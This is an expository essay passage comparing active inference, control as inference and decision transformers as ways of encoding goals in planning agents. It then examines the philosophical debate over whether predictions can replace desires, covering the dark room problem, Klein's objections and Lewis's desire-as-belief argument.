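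A designer could reply that 0.9 was the wrong number for a fox that wants food. Da Costa and colleagues set the preferred probability of a state in proportion to exp(β × reward), where a larger β sharpens the preference. If food has a reward of 1 and no food a reward of 0, a preference of 0.9 corresponds to a β of about 2.2. Raising β to 3 raises the preference to 0.95. The buried store now has the lower score, 0.05 against 0.15 for the dustbins, so the fox digs. The fox switches to digging when the preference rises above about 0.924.

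Sharpening the preference this far is enough for these three plans, but not for every set of plans. A plan that fed the fox exactly 95% of the time would have a divergence of zero, so it would still beat a plan that always fed it. The difference between matching and maximising disappears only as β goes to infinity. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in this limit any plan that minimises G also maximises expected reward, and entropy only breaks ties.

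Even then, a standard agent that plans several steps ahead can fail to maximise reward. It judges each possible next action by all the sequences that begin with that action, including continuations it would never choose once it got there. A newer method, sophisticated inference, scores each action on the assumption that every later action will be the best available, and Da Costa and colleagues prove that it maximises reward over any finite number of steps. Both results assume that the agent already knows how the world works.

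A prior can therefore do exactly what a utility function does, but only when it gives zero probability to everything except the best outcome. Such a prior is sensible as a goal but would be absurd as an expectation, because the fox would regard every missed meal as impossible.

### Four versions of the same goal

Torresan and colleagues tested how much the form of the preference distribution matters. Their agents had to get from the top left corner of a three-by-three grid to the bottom right. Each episode lasted five steps, which left time for four moves. With four options for each move, an agent had 256 plans to consider, and only the six with two moves down and two to the right reached the goal. The agents could see which square they were on, and a given move from a given square always had the same result, but they had to learn what the moves did.

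The researchers varied the goal in two ways. A hard goal put nearly all the preferred probability on one square, while a soft goal spread it over several squares by distance from the target. In what the researchers call goal shaping, some agents also had a separate preference for each step, which led them along a path to the corner. The others had only the final goal. Ten agents of each of the four kinds played 200 episodes.

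With hard goals and shaping, all ten agents reached the corner in every episode from the eighth on. With soft goals and shaping, the agents learned more slowly, and some still failed occasionally after the seventeenth episode. Without shaping, performance improved, fell sharply at around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60% of the agents succeeding in most of the remaining episodes. These agents were on the goal square 15% of the time with soft goals and 14.2% with hard ones, out of a possible 20%, since they could reach it only on the last of the five steps. With ten agents of each kind, the difference between soft and hard goals is too small to mean much, but shaping clearly helped.

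Shaping also had a drawback. The agents that had it settled on one of the six routes and learned less about the rest of the grid, whereas the agents without it eventually found all six. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents without shaping might cope better if something blocked a route, but did not test this.

Agents without shaping sometimes rated plans that failed above plans that worked. Torresan and colleagues attribute this to the risk term. An agent that has rarely tried a plan doesn't know where it leads, so it spreads its prediction over many squares. This is closer to a sharp preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square would be.

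Suppose, for example, that the preference distribution gives the corner 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. If an agent knows it will land on a wrong square, the divergence at that step is 4.6. If it has no idea where it will land, the divergence is only 1.9. A familiar plan that works passes through three wrong squares before it reaches the corner, and its risks add up to about 13.9. A completely unfamiliar plan has a risk of 1.9 at each of four steps, or about 7.6 in total, so it looks much better than the plan that is known to succeed. Shaping removes the problem because the squares on the way to the corner are no longer wrong.

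The fox preferred the dustbins for the same reason, since in both cases the divergence falls when the agent is less sure of the result. The effect is somewhat useful here because an agent that tries unfamiliar plans finds out where they lead, and Torresan and colleagues describe it as an implicit drive to explore. At each step, the agents added up the probabilities of all the plans that included a given move at that step and made the move with the highest total, rather than following the single most probable plan. This gave them some protection from their own mistaken ratings, because the six good plans all go down or right, and their combined probability usually outweighed that of the other plans.

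### Supposing that the agent has succeeded

Control as inference leaves the model's predictions unchanged and puts the goal in a separate variable. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect as much numerical reward as possible. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) adds a yes-or-no variable to the model for each moment, which is true if the agent did well then. The probability that it is true is exp(reward), so a reward of 0 makes success certain and a reward of −1 gives it a probability of 0.37.

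Positive rewards would give "probabilities" above 1, but, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, one can subtract a constant from all the rewards without changing which behaviour is best. Levine grants that the exponential may look like a "peculiar and arbitrary choice". It works because rewards add up while probabilities multiply, so that the probability of success at every step is the exponential of the total reward. If one then supposes that the agent succeeded throughout, the probability of any course of events is proportional to

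P(course of events) × exp(total reward).

In a deterministic world, the course of action with the highest reward becomes the most probable, and the probability of the others falls exponentially as their reward decreases. To choose an action, the agent works backwards from the last step, calculating the probability of success from each state onwards. It then gives each action a probability based on how likely success is to follow it.

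The agent supposes that it will succeed, but it doesn't have to believe this. A detective can suppose that a man will come home with butter and work out which shop he must visit first, without believing that the man will bring any home. Supposing success helps the agent choose what to do and doesn't change its estimate of its chances.

However, the action that someone probably took, given that he succeeded, may not be the one that gives him the best chance of success. Suppose the man goes to the corner shop on nine days out of ten and finds butter there 30% of the time. On the tenth day he goes to the market, which has butter 90% of the time. The probability that he goes to the corner shop and finds butter is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and for the market it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If he comes home with butter, the probability that he went to the corner shop is 0.27/0.36, or 0.75. The detective is right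 to conclude that he probably went there, but a man who wants butter would do better to go to the market, which is three times as likely to have it. If the man chose his shop at random with these new probabilities, he would find butter 45% of the time, which is better than his current 36% but half the rate he would get by always going to the market.

The error comes from the prior over actions, which here is the man's habit. Levine avoids it by giving every action the same prior, which makes the market three times as probable as the corner shop. He also points out that one can always treat an uneven prior as part of the reward. The man's habit counts for ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, in favour of the corner shop, while the better stock counts for ln(0.9/0.3), or 1.1, in favour of the market. His habit outweighs the better stock because the calculation treats habit as something he values.

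Sharpening helps here too. If the man takes the new probabilities as his prior and supposes success again, the odds on the corner shop fall from 3:1 to 1:1, and then to 1:3. Each round has the same effect as increasing the reward, and after enough rounds he will almost always go to the market.

Decision transformers are the simplest agents of this kind. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) explains how they work. Engineers train a neural network on records of past behaviour, such as games, in which each step is labelled with the return, meaning the total reward the player went on to collect. The network learns to predict the next action from the current state and the return. To make the same network play, the engineers replace the observed return with a high one that they want, and carry out whatever action the network predicts. The network has no separate goal or method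 of planning.

A decision transformer's prior over actions comes from the people or programs that produced its records, so it can inherit their habits. A comment under *On Goal-Models*, an online essay that treats goals as models of how the world should be, calls decision transformers "a great toy model" and lists several faults. They don't reliably pick the action most likely to lead to the chosen outcome. They also don't distinguish causation from correlation. For example, if doctors give a mild drug mostly to patients who are not very ill, then most patients who recover quickly will have had that drug, and a network given quick recovery as its goal will prescribe it to everyone. Their choices also depend on implicit predictions about later actions. A chess program might avoid a brilliant sacrifice because the players in its records usually failed to follow it up.

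### When luck looks like skill

A network can still choose badly when every action has an equal prior. Paster and colleagues describe a game with three actions, which the recorded players chose equally often. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles, and one of these pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. Among the episodes that paid 1, two thirds came from the safe action and one third from this gamble. A network given a target return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, or about −0.17. More data won't help, because the network has already learned the correct proportions for episodes that paid 1. The error arises because those episodes exclude the ones in which the same gamble lost.

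Levine found the same fault in the mathematics of control as inference, where the probability of success is the exponential of the reward. Suppose a safe action has a reward of −1, while a gamble has a reward of either 0 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is far worse on average, at −5, but its probability of success is about 0.50, against 0.37 for the safe action. This is because the exponential of −10 is so close to zero that a disaster hardly differs from an ordinary failure. If the two actions start out equally likely, conditioning on success gives the gamble a probability of 58%. Sharpening makes this worse, as doubling all the rewards raises the probability to 79%.

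The inference itself is correct. Anyone who learns that a gambler came home rich should conclude that she probably gambled and that she was lucky. But the inference misleads an agent that uses it to choose an action, because the agent can choose to gamble but can't choose to be lucky. Levine's remedy is to hold the model's probabilities for chance events fixed while the agent infers its actions. The value of the gamble is then its average reward of −5, so the safe action has the higher value.

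Researchers disagree about what to call the result. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku (2024) compared planning with the usual kinds of probabilistic inference, each of which corresponds to a particular weighting of the entropy terms in one general formula. They found that planning has its own weighting, and that the kinds of inference earlier work had used for planning are adequate only when chance plays a small part. So planning is still inference in the mathematical sense, and the same algorithms apply. But to plan well, an agent must distinguish what it controls from what it doesn't, and not just infer from an accurate model what probably happened if all went well.

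Paster and colleagues took a similar approach to repairing decision transformers. They prove that such a network can reliably achieve a target only if knowing that someone reached the target reveals nothing about how chance events turned out. Their method, ESPER, sorts the recorded episodes into groups that meet this condition and labels each episode with its group's average return. All the episodes with the bad gamble are then labeled about −2.5, even those where the gamble won. In the gambling game, the ordinary decision transformer averaged −0.02 at best, while ESPER reached the maximum of 1. ESPER also did better in Connect Four against an opponent who played partly at random (0.99 versus 0.80) and in the number puzzle 2048 (0.81 versus 0.57).

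Another weakness, according to *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023), is that the exponential of the reward ignores the agent's uncertainty about its own model. If an agent is unsure how much reward an action brings, the formula gives it no reason to find out, so agents of this type can perform poorly even in simple tasks that require sustained exploration. Active inference agents tend to do the opposite, giving up preferred outcomes for information even when they have no use for it.

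### Where each method keeps the goal

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, put the two methods into the same notation and found that they differ mainly in how they encode value. Active inference encodes it in the model itself, as a prior that favours rewarding observations. Millidge and colleagues write that this gives the agent a biased model that "preferentially predicts our preferences being fulfilled". Control as inference adds a variable for success and leaves the rest of the model as accurate as the agent can make it, which they say keeps perception and goals strictly apart.

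The choice affects how the agent explores. In active inference, the goal is a prior over observations, so the score contains a term for expected information and the agent explores in order to learn. Control as inference has no such term, and its agents explore only because the method rewards some randomness in their actions. Millidge and colleagues also show that, in a fully visible world, active inference turns into control as inference if the designer builds the bias into the link between states and observations and leaves the prior over observations alone. That link can then no longer describe what the agent will really see, because it encodes the goal instead.

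"Biased" is a fair description of the formula, but not of the agent's predictions. The fox calculates its chance of finding food in the dustbins from A and B alone and gets 0.8, which is accurate. It uses C only when it compares that figure with 0.9. If the preference altered the predictions, so that every plan seemed to offer food with probability 0.9, the fox would have no basis for choosing between them. A planning agent differs in this respect from the raised arm, which moves because of a false prediction that it is already up. To choose well, an agent needs one distribution for what will happen and another for what it is aiming at. The second plainly isn't a forecast put to a new use, though whether it is a belief or a desire under another name is a separate question.

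*Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) combines the two methods. Its agent learns a model of the world from scratch with neural networks. The agent's preference distribution is proportional to exp(reward), as in control as inference, and it scores plans by a form of expected free energy. While it plans, it holds the probabilities of chance events fixed so that it doesn't count on luck. Chance disturbances in its model are also equally large everywhere. The only uncertainty that can improve a plan's score is therefore the kind the agent can reduce by learning, so it has no reason to prefer a gamble whose odds it already knows.

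They tested it on four standard control problems in which the agent gets no useful reward until it comes near the goal. In one, it has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. By its tenth attempt, the agent kept the pendulum upright 75% of the time. The best competing method managed 27%, although the researchers had tuned its curiosity separately for each problem. When they removed the terms for information, the agent never got the pendulum upright in its tenth attempt, while random movement kept it upright 3% of the time. The goal was too far ahead for the agent to foresee, so all its plans seemed equally good and it stayed near its starting point. In balancing a pole on a cart, where random movements often reach the goal by accident, the agent managed 89% both with and without curiosity. In driving an underpowered car up a hill, it managed 38%, barely better than the 32% for random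 movement.

Nuijten and de Vries show that weakening the preference is mathematically the same as giving information more weight. C therefore determines how curious the agent is, as well as what it seeks and whether it matches or maximises. One preference strength worked for all four problems, though they expect larger problems to need a different one. They gave the agent the reward function from the start. The agent had to learn how a pendulum moves and how to swing one upright, but the reward function already specified that upright was the goal.

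## Whether agents built on prediction still have desires

The simulated fox chose its meals by comparing its predictions with a preference distribution, which active inference researchers classify as a prior belief. If that classification is right, the fox looks for food without wanting any. Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark defend a much broader version of this idea, that the mind needs only one kind of state, a prediction with its precision, to fill all the roles that Humeans divide between beliefs and desires.

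### One state for two jobs

Clark (2020), in *Beyond desire?*, writes that "a single construct here plays the role of belief and desire". As Junker and colleagues describe his account, someone who wants a cup of coffee predicts that she is already drinking it. The prediction is false at first, and the error disappears once she has made the coffee and started to drink. On this account, longer-term wants are predictions over longer periods, and the strength of a want is the precision of the prediction.

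Yon and colleagues give the example of a hungry rat that presses a lever for food. A Humean would say the rat presses the lever because it wants food and believes the lever will bring it. If the rat has only predictions, it presses because it expects to press, and it expects to press because it expects not to be hungry.

It is unclear whether this account eliminates desires or explains what they are. Writers on predictive processing call a mind without goals or rewards a "desert landscape". Friston has sometimes endorsed that picture, while Clark thinks desires exist and consist of webs of prior beliefs.

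Dewhurst (2017), in *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, considers two possibilities. The first is that beliefs and desires may both turn out to be "action-oriented predictions", much as water turned out to be H₂O. The second is that a desire may be only a feeling that accompanies the reduction of prediction error and causes nothing. Dewhurst quotes the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who writes that error minimisation drives action "rather than what the agent wants to do". But if a desire is a prediction, this contrast disappears, since the error exists only because of what the agent wants. A Humean would reject both views, but only the second denies that people act because of their desires.

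### The dark room

An agent whose only aim is to avoid surprise should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in the room will ever contradict its predictions. Animals don't do this, and critics of predictive processing call this mismatch the dark room problem. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate the problem as a conversation in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*.

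Friston answers the dark room problem by arguing that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its surroundings. If an animal's model gives darkness at midday a probability of 0.01, each moment in the dark room at that hour has a surprise of −ln 0.01, or 4.6. For a cave animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.99, the surprise is only 0.01. The room is equally monotonous for both animals, but only the cave animal has a reason to stay, and Friston points out that such animals exist. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) concludes that the dark room problem rests on a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

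Chris Thornton, the information theorist in the conversation, objects that Friston's answer is compatible with almost any behaviour. He imagines four robot cameras at a football match that all minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture, one camera moves to get a sharper view and crashes into a barrier. Another does nothing, because its model makes blobs unsurprising. A third wanders off and ends up in front of a tartan flag, whose texture suits its model best. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. To predict any of this, one would need to know the cameras' models as well as the fact that they minimise surprise.

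Friston partly accepts this. He compares his principle to natural selection, in which fit animals are the ones that survive, and argues that evolution selects models as it selects bodies. That explains fairly well why no animal has a model that would make it starve in the dark. But to explain what a particular animal does now, we need to know what its model contains, and the avoidance of surprise adds little. A hungry animal will leave the dark room only if its model contains an expectation of food.

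### An unshakeable expectation of food

In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark defend this solution, which relies on optimistic priors. An animal with such priors expects a full stomach and steady blood sugar whatever its present condition. As it gets hungrier in the dark room, its prediction errors grow, and it can remove them only by going out to eat. The expectation has to resist change, because an animal that learned from experience in the ordinary way would come to expect darkness and hunger.

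Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest several reasons why some predictions resist revision. Some predictions about the body have high precision from birth, habits gain precision through repetition, and people adopt other expectations from their parents and peers. No prediction always takes priority. In a hunger striker, for example, another prediction presumably outweighs the one about a full stomach.

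Junker and colleagues describe a simulation from 2009 that shows how an expectation can store a goal. Friston and two colleagues first led an agent through the correct movements while it could not intervene, so that it learned to expect the sensations that went with them. When they then let it act, it made the movements that produced those sensations. But the researchers had chosen which movements to demonstrate. If they had led the agent through a useless routine, it would presumably have learned to expect the sensations of that routine instead.

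Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, add that leaving the dark room can reduce surprise in the long run. An agent that explores will make more errors at first but predict better later, so an agent that plans far enough ahead should be curious. They were answering the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone, who had objected that people also ride rollercoasters and read poetry, which may bring no practical benefit even in the long run. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain those activities in detail, but they think it generates testable models of others, such as eye movements. Curiosity gives an agent a reason to leave the room while there is something to learn outside, but once the agent knows its surroundings thoroughly, it needs another reason to go and find food.

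Optimistic priors leave a further problem, because people also make confident predictions about things they don't want. A learner driver may be certain that she will fail her test, but she doesn't usually make mistakes on purpose to ensure it, and if she passes, she happily drops the prediction. When she expects food and goes hungry, however, she looks for something to eat. A defender of optimistic priors can say that only the expectation of food has the high precision that leads to action. But the driver was certain too, so precision in this sense can't be the same as confidence. Something else must determine whether a prediction leads to action or is revised to fit the evidence.

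### Klein's contaminated water

Colin Klein has made the most detailed case against replacing desires with predictions. In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), he argues that attempts to solve the dark room problem with predictions alone either don't fit the evidence or require an impossible amount of computation. His chapter *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021) adds a dilemma, which Junker and colleagues set out.

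Suppose a woman drinks when she is thirsty because her brain predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". This prediction must persist despite contrary evidence to explain why she drinks, but it must also be open to revision to explain how she learns what is worth drinking. If evidence could revise it, a long walk without water would weaken it, because she would be thirsty and not drink. If evidence couldn't revise it, she would go on drinking the water even after learning that it was contaminated.

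A simple calculation shows that no intermediate degree of stubbornness will work. Suppose the prediction rests on ten remembered occasions of thirst, and she drank on nine of them, so its probability is 0.9. A day with ten more occasions and no water halves it to 9/20, or 0.45. If the prediction rests on 10,000 occasions instead, the same day lowers it only to 0.899. But then she would have to refuse 8,000 drinks before it fell to a half, yet one warning notice is enough to stop her. The notice doesn't contain more evidence than the long walk, but its evidence is about the water, while the walk's is about how often she drinks.

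One could build the exception into the prediction: "unless the water is contaminated, when I am thirsty, I drink it". But the prediction would need a similar exception for every other reason not to drink, and Junker and colleagues find it implausible that animals are born with such complete expectations. On the simpler Humean explanation, the woman comes to prefer bottled drinks to tap water, and her other beliefs don't change.

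Contaminated water is not the best example for Klein's purpose, however. The woman wants to quench her thirst without falling ill, and she wants tap water only as a means to that. When she reads the notice, she loses this instrumental desire because her belief about the water has changed, just as someone stops wanting to catch a train after learning that it is cancelled. A defender of predictions can give a similar explanation. The woman stubbornly predicts that she will be healthy and not thirsty, and she uses her model of the world to work out which drinks would make that true. When the model changes, so does her prediction about the tap, but the stubborn prediction stays the same.

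This reply has two problems. The brain must now compare possible actions with a standard, so it needs more than a single prediction and a reflex. The reply also doesn't explain how someone's basic tastes can change. If a man who has loved the taste of coffee for years stops liking it after an illness, he may have learned nothing new about what coffee does. If his prediction resisted change strongly enough to make him get coffee every morning, it should also have survived the illness.

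### What decides the precision

Yon and colleagues say the difficulty arises because precision is "zero-sum". A prediction gains weight only if the evidence loses weight, so a prediction precise enough to act as a desire can't also be a belief that responds to evidence.

Yon and colleagues add two medical examples that they think are hard to explain without separate beliefs and desires. People with a drug addiction can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel a strong urge to do something they believe will have no effect.

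The examples show that wanting something differs from expecting to enjoy it. They are less effective against Clark, who can say that the same person predicts very precisely that she will take the drug and also predicts that it will be unpleasant. These predictions don't contradict each other. Clark would still need to explain why the first is so precise when nothing she expects from the drug gives her a reason to take it.

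The explanation can't be that she raises the precision because she wants the drug. Junker and colleagues point out that this would bring desire in "through the back door". It would also explain what she does by assuming a smaller agent inside her who makes the choice.

Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, propose that feelings set the precision of an agent's predictions. Some predictions, which they call first priors, take priority over the rest. Feelings help the agent interpret its situation in light of these priors and shift precision between predictions. As a result, people experience their surroundings as invitations to act. A hungry person might notice a bakery that someone who has just eaten would walk past.

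Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, makes a similar proposal and concludes that dividing belief from desire is unnecessary. In this account, a desire begins as a general inference about how the agent's feelings are changing and ends as an inference about how precise the agent's particular plans of action should be.

These proposals don't need the smaller agent, since feelings could adjust precision without anyone deciding to. It is less clear that they can do without desires. A feeling that makes eating more attractive when the body lacks food, and less attractive afterwards, does what Humeans think hunger does. Kiverstein and colleagues seem to accept this, because they set out to explain what it is to be a creature with desires. Krupnik's conclusion needs more support, because even if the brain reaches its desires by inference, they may still respond to evidence differently from beliefs.

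### The agent that prefers red

Junker and colleagues argue that the two sides have been discussing different theories under one name. In what they call optimistic predictive processing, an agent acts because it falsely and stubbornly predicts that things are already as they should be. In preference predictive processing, which they date to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues, the agent predicts the results of several plans and uses expected free energy to compare them with preferred outcomes. They think desires clearly have a place in the second theory but none in the first.

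Their example is an agent in a world where everything is either red or blue. Its preference distribution, C, favours seeing red. At first it doesn't know which places are which colour, so it explores, and it finds only blue. It correctly learns this and stores it in matrix A, but C doesn't change, so the agent still prefers red even though it knows its world is blue.

The value of having two states is clear when the agent's situation changes. Suppose C gives red a probability of 0.9 and blue 0.1, and an agent in a blue room learns that a door leads to a red one. The risk is −ln 0.1, or 2.3, for staying and −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, for going through the door. By the softmax rule, the agent will go through the door nine times out of ten, even if it has seen nothing but blue for years.

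An agent with only one expectation about colour couldn't both learn about its world and keep its goal. If its expectation of red could not change, it would never learn that its world was blue. If the expectation could change, the agent would come to expect blue, so when a door to a red room opened, it would find the red room surprising and stay where it was.

Junker and colleagues call C a desire because the agent uses it as the standard for choosing plans and doesn't revise it by the rule it uses for beliefs about its surroundings. Both reasons are necessary. A person's knowledge of Latin grammar doesn't change with the weather, but that doesn't make it a desire. A delusion may also resist all evidence without being anything the person is trying to bring about. A forecast can help someone choose a plan, but it changes whenever the evidence does. Unlike these, C both resists the evidence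 and determines which results count as success.

The argument depends on how a particular agent updates C. In some models the agent learns its preferences from whatever it observes most often, so after enough time in the blue world it would come to prefer blue. In those models, storing preferences in a separate matrix does not make them independent of beliefs.

### Ties and temptations

Junker and colleagues also test the theories on ties between options. In the traditional example, a donkey stands exactly between two equally attractive bales of hay and must choose one or starve. In optimistic predictive processing, the donkey would have two incompatible predictions of equal precision, eating on the left and eating on the right. If its brain combined them as it combines a prediction with a signal from the muscles, it would predict its current position, halfway between the bales.

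A defender could say that a hidden prior always favours one side, or that random noise in the brain determines the choice. Junker and colleagues answer that both replies deny that real ties exist. The appeal to hidden priors also means inferring preferences from whatever the agent does, so the agent could never act against its strongest desire.

The donkey test is much weaker than the red and blue world, because adding desires doesn't break a tie either. If the donkey wants both bales equally and believes they are equally near, its beliefs and desires give it no reason to choose one over the other. Junker and colleagues mention that some philosophers therefore add intentions as a third kind of state. The agents in the preference theory avoid starving because the softmax rule gives each plan a probability of one half and the program then picks one at random. A random choice between two predictions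 would keep the optimistic donkey from starving too. Ties show that a theory needs a way of choosing that is separate from its way of comparing options, but not that the comparison involves desires.

Temptation is a better test. Junker and colleagues describe a dieter looking at a cake. In the preference theory, she can recognise that the cake would satisfy one of her preferences and still choose the plan that fits her diet. In the optimistic theory, she has to predict stubbornly that she won't eat the cake, and it is hard to say what her continuing desire for it is. It could be a second, weaker prediction that she will eat it, but someone who has kept to a diet for years may have no real doubt that she will refuse and still want the cake.

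### Preferences under other names

Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston take the opposite view of the same models in their textbook *Active Inference* (2022). In a passage that Junker and colleagues quote, they write that an agent using expected free energy implicitly holds a prior belief that it will realise its preferences. Preferring one plan to another is then "simply a belief" about its own future actions. They admit this is an "apparently strange move" to anyone used to treating value and belief as separate.

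Their description fits the agent's preferences among plans better than its preferences among outcomes. The fox gave the plan of searching the dustbins a probability of 43%, which is a forecast of its own behaviour. An observer could check that forecast by counting how often the fox went to the dustbins. But the fox calculated the 43% from C, and nothing it observed could have shown that C was wrong.

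If the blue-world agent's preference for red is a belief that it will see red, it conflicts with the agent's nearly certain belief, from its model, that it will see only blue. A defender could reply that the preference is a belief about what creatures of its kind normally see, and that this agent is in an unusual place. But years of seeing blue ought to count at least slightly against that belief too, and in the standard models they leave it unchanged. Junker and colleagues explain the textbook's wording by noting that "belief" in Bayesian mathematics just means a probability distribution. A distribution can serve as a forecast or a target, depending on how the rest of the agent uses it.

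Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, reach a similar conclusion from within active inference. They distinguish models of movement, which need not contain desires, from models of decisions, which do. Although no term in the equations is called "desire", they identify terms for what an agent desires and how strongly. In the fox, these would be the outcomes with the highest values in C and how far those values exceed the rest.

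In one simulation, an agent leaves a dark room either to obtain a reward or to gain information. The mathematics distinguishes these two drives, although in everyday speech we might describe both as wanting to leave. On this view, solving the dark room problem requires desires, or at least something that serves the same function.

More recently, Friston himself co-authored a paper that describes these agents in Humean terms. *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) states that active inference "explicitly preserves" the structure of beliefs and desires. The agent's estimates of the state of the world are its beliefs, and its preferences among observations are its desires. The paper cites Junker and colleagues in its account of the debate.

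Wilson and colleagues then propose a way to measure agency, using a simulated T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and the agent can't leave an arm once it has entered. It can also visit a cue that reveals which arm holds the cheese. They measure the agent's empowerment, which is the most information its choice of action could carry about what it will observe next.

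At the start, the left and right arms each offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent has only two distinguishable options, an arm or the cue, and its empowerment is 1 bit. Inside an arm, every action has the same result, so empowerment falls to 0. After visiting the cue, the agent can tell all three actions apart, and empowerment rises to about 1.58 bits.

These figures measure how much control the agent believes it has, and they would be the same for an agent that preferred the shock. Because preferences don't affect it, empowerment in this form can't show whether an agent has desires, but it does illustrate how separate preferences are from beliefs in these models. Wilson and colleagues rely on that separation when they suggest that, as AI agents gain empowerment, the people who govern them should depend more on shaping their preferences and less on outside constraints. The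 suggestion makes sense only if people can change what an agent prefers without changing what it believes about the world.

### Words and updating rules

Much of the disagreement about these planning agents is about words. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* (2014) introduces an agent's "prior beliefs" about the outcomes it hopes to reach, then calls them "goals" from there on without changing any of the calculations. *Hierarchical Active Inference* (2018) states that active inference has no separate representation of an outcome's value, because prior beliefs include it. But in the paper's own example, a player who can accept a low offer or wait for a higher one has a prior preference for the higher one. The number representing this preference does the same thing in the program whether a researcher calls it a belief, a value or a desire.

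The broader claim that physics leaves no room for desires may also be just a matter of wording. Friston's free energy principle applies to anything that keeps itself in existence, and on one interpretation it means only that such things behave as if they were minimising free energy. Junker and colleagues observe that this description would fit rocks and oil drops as well as people. It therefore can't settle whether any of them has desires, because the mechanisms inside them may be entirely different.

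An agent whose target changes with the evidence, like its other beliefs, will behave differently from one whose target does not. If both start with red as their target and spend a long time in a blue world, the first will ignore an open door to a red room and the second will go through it. An observer could tell them apart without deciding whether to call the target a belief or a desire. Clark claims that a single state serves as both. That claim is therefore testable, at least in principle, and it looks doubtful for agents that can learn that their world is not as they would like it to be.

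The brain may still control movement without separating beliefs from desires. Raising an arm needs only a precise prediction and a reflex, and no part of that circuit has to represent where the arm is separately from where it should be. A brain could choose a plan by comparing options with its preferences, then carry it out by sending predictions to the muscles. Smith and colleagues' distinction between decisions and movements allows for this, as does Yon and colleagues' concession that some levels of the brain may not separate beliefs from desires.

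The red and blue agent shows only that desires can vary independently of beliefs. Someone could still design an agent whose desires always followed certain of its beliefs, such as those about what is good. Klein's challenge draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that "any values can go with any credences." Lewis used probability theory to argue that a rational agent's desires could not be tied to its beliefs in this way.

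## Formal limits on turning beliefs into desires

Lewis's opponents hold that a belief about what is good can move a person to act. In *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted in 1999), Lewis gives them an example. A philosophy department must choose between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is an old friend of one of the professors and would be a pleasant colleague. Meane would be an unpleasant one, but he is slightly better at philosophy. The professor votes for Meane because she believes hiring him would be good, all things considered.

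Lewis answers that some desires are warm and others are cold. The professor would enjoy working with Neiss and feels no enthusiasm for hiring the best philosopher. But she does want to hire the best philosopher, and this cold desire explains her vote. Lewis's opponents can accept this and ask where the cold desire comes from. Perhaps any rational person who believes that something would be good must want it to the same degree. This is the desire-as-belief thesis, which Lewis wrote as an equation:

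V(A) = P(good A).

A is any statement, such as "Meane gets the job". V(A) is how much the professor wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(good A) is her credence that A would be good.

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that Lewis saw no difference between a desire that necessarily accompanies a belief and a single state that is both, so his argument targets both ideas. It does not rule out that a belief sometimes causes a desire. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, add that even a Humean could accept the equation as a rule that rational people follow, since the rule doesn't make the belief and the desire identical. Lewis disputes that anyone could keep following the rule as she learns more.

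### Lewis's proof

The proof uses the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of value. The value of A is the average value of the possible worlds in which A is true, weighted by how likely each world is if A is true:

V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × V(w).

Suppose hiring Meane is worth 0.9 if he settles down and 0.4 if he quarrels with everyone, and he has a 60% chance of settling down. Then V(A) is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.7. If the professor learns only that Meane has the job, these figures stay the same, because they were already calculated on the assumption that he had it. Philosophers call this property Invariance.

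If the thesis is a rule of rationality, it must hold both before and after she learns A. Before, it sets V(A) equal to P(good A). Afterwards, it sets V(A) equal to P(good A | A), her new credence that A is good. Since V(A) hasn't changed, the two credences must be equal:

P(good A | A) = P(good A).

Whether Meane gets the job must be independent of whether that would be good, whatever the professor has learned so far. But ordinary learning can easily make the two dependent.

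Suppose the department has voted but hasn't announced the result. The professor gives a probability of 1/2 that Meane was hired and 1/2 that hiring him would be good, and treats the two as independent. A cynical colleague who knows the result then tells her, "If hiring Meane would be a mistake, we've hired him." Taken literally, this rules out only one of the four combinations, the one in which hiring him would be a mistake and the department hasn't hired him.

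| | Before the remark | After the remark | After it, given that Meane has the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Hired, and it is a mistake | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Not hired, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Not hired, and it would be a mistake | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Credence that hiring him is good | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

After the remark, her credence that hiring Meane would be good is 2/3, but it is only 1/2 given that he has the job. The goodness of hiring him is therefore no longer independent of his having the job. If the thesis held at the start, V(A) was 1/2, and it is still 1/2, because the remark ruled out no worlds in which Meane has the job. But the thesis now requires V(A) to be 2/3.

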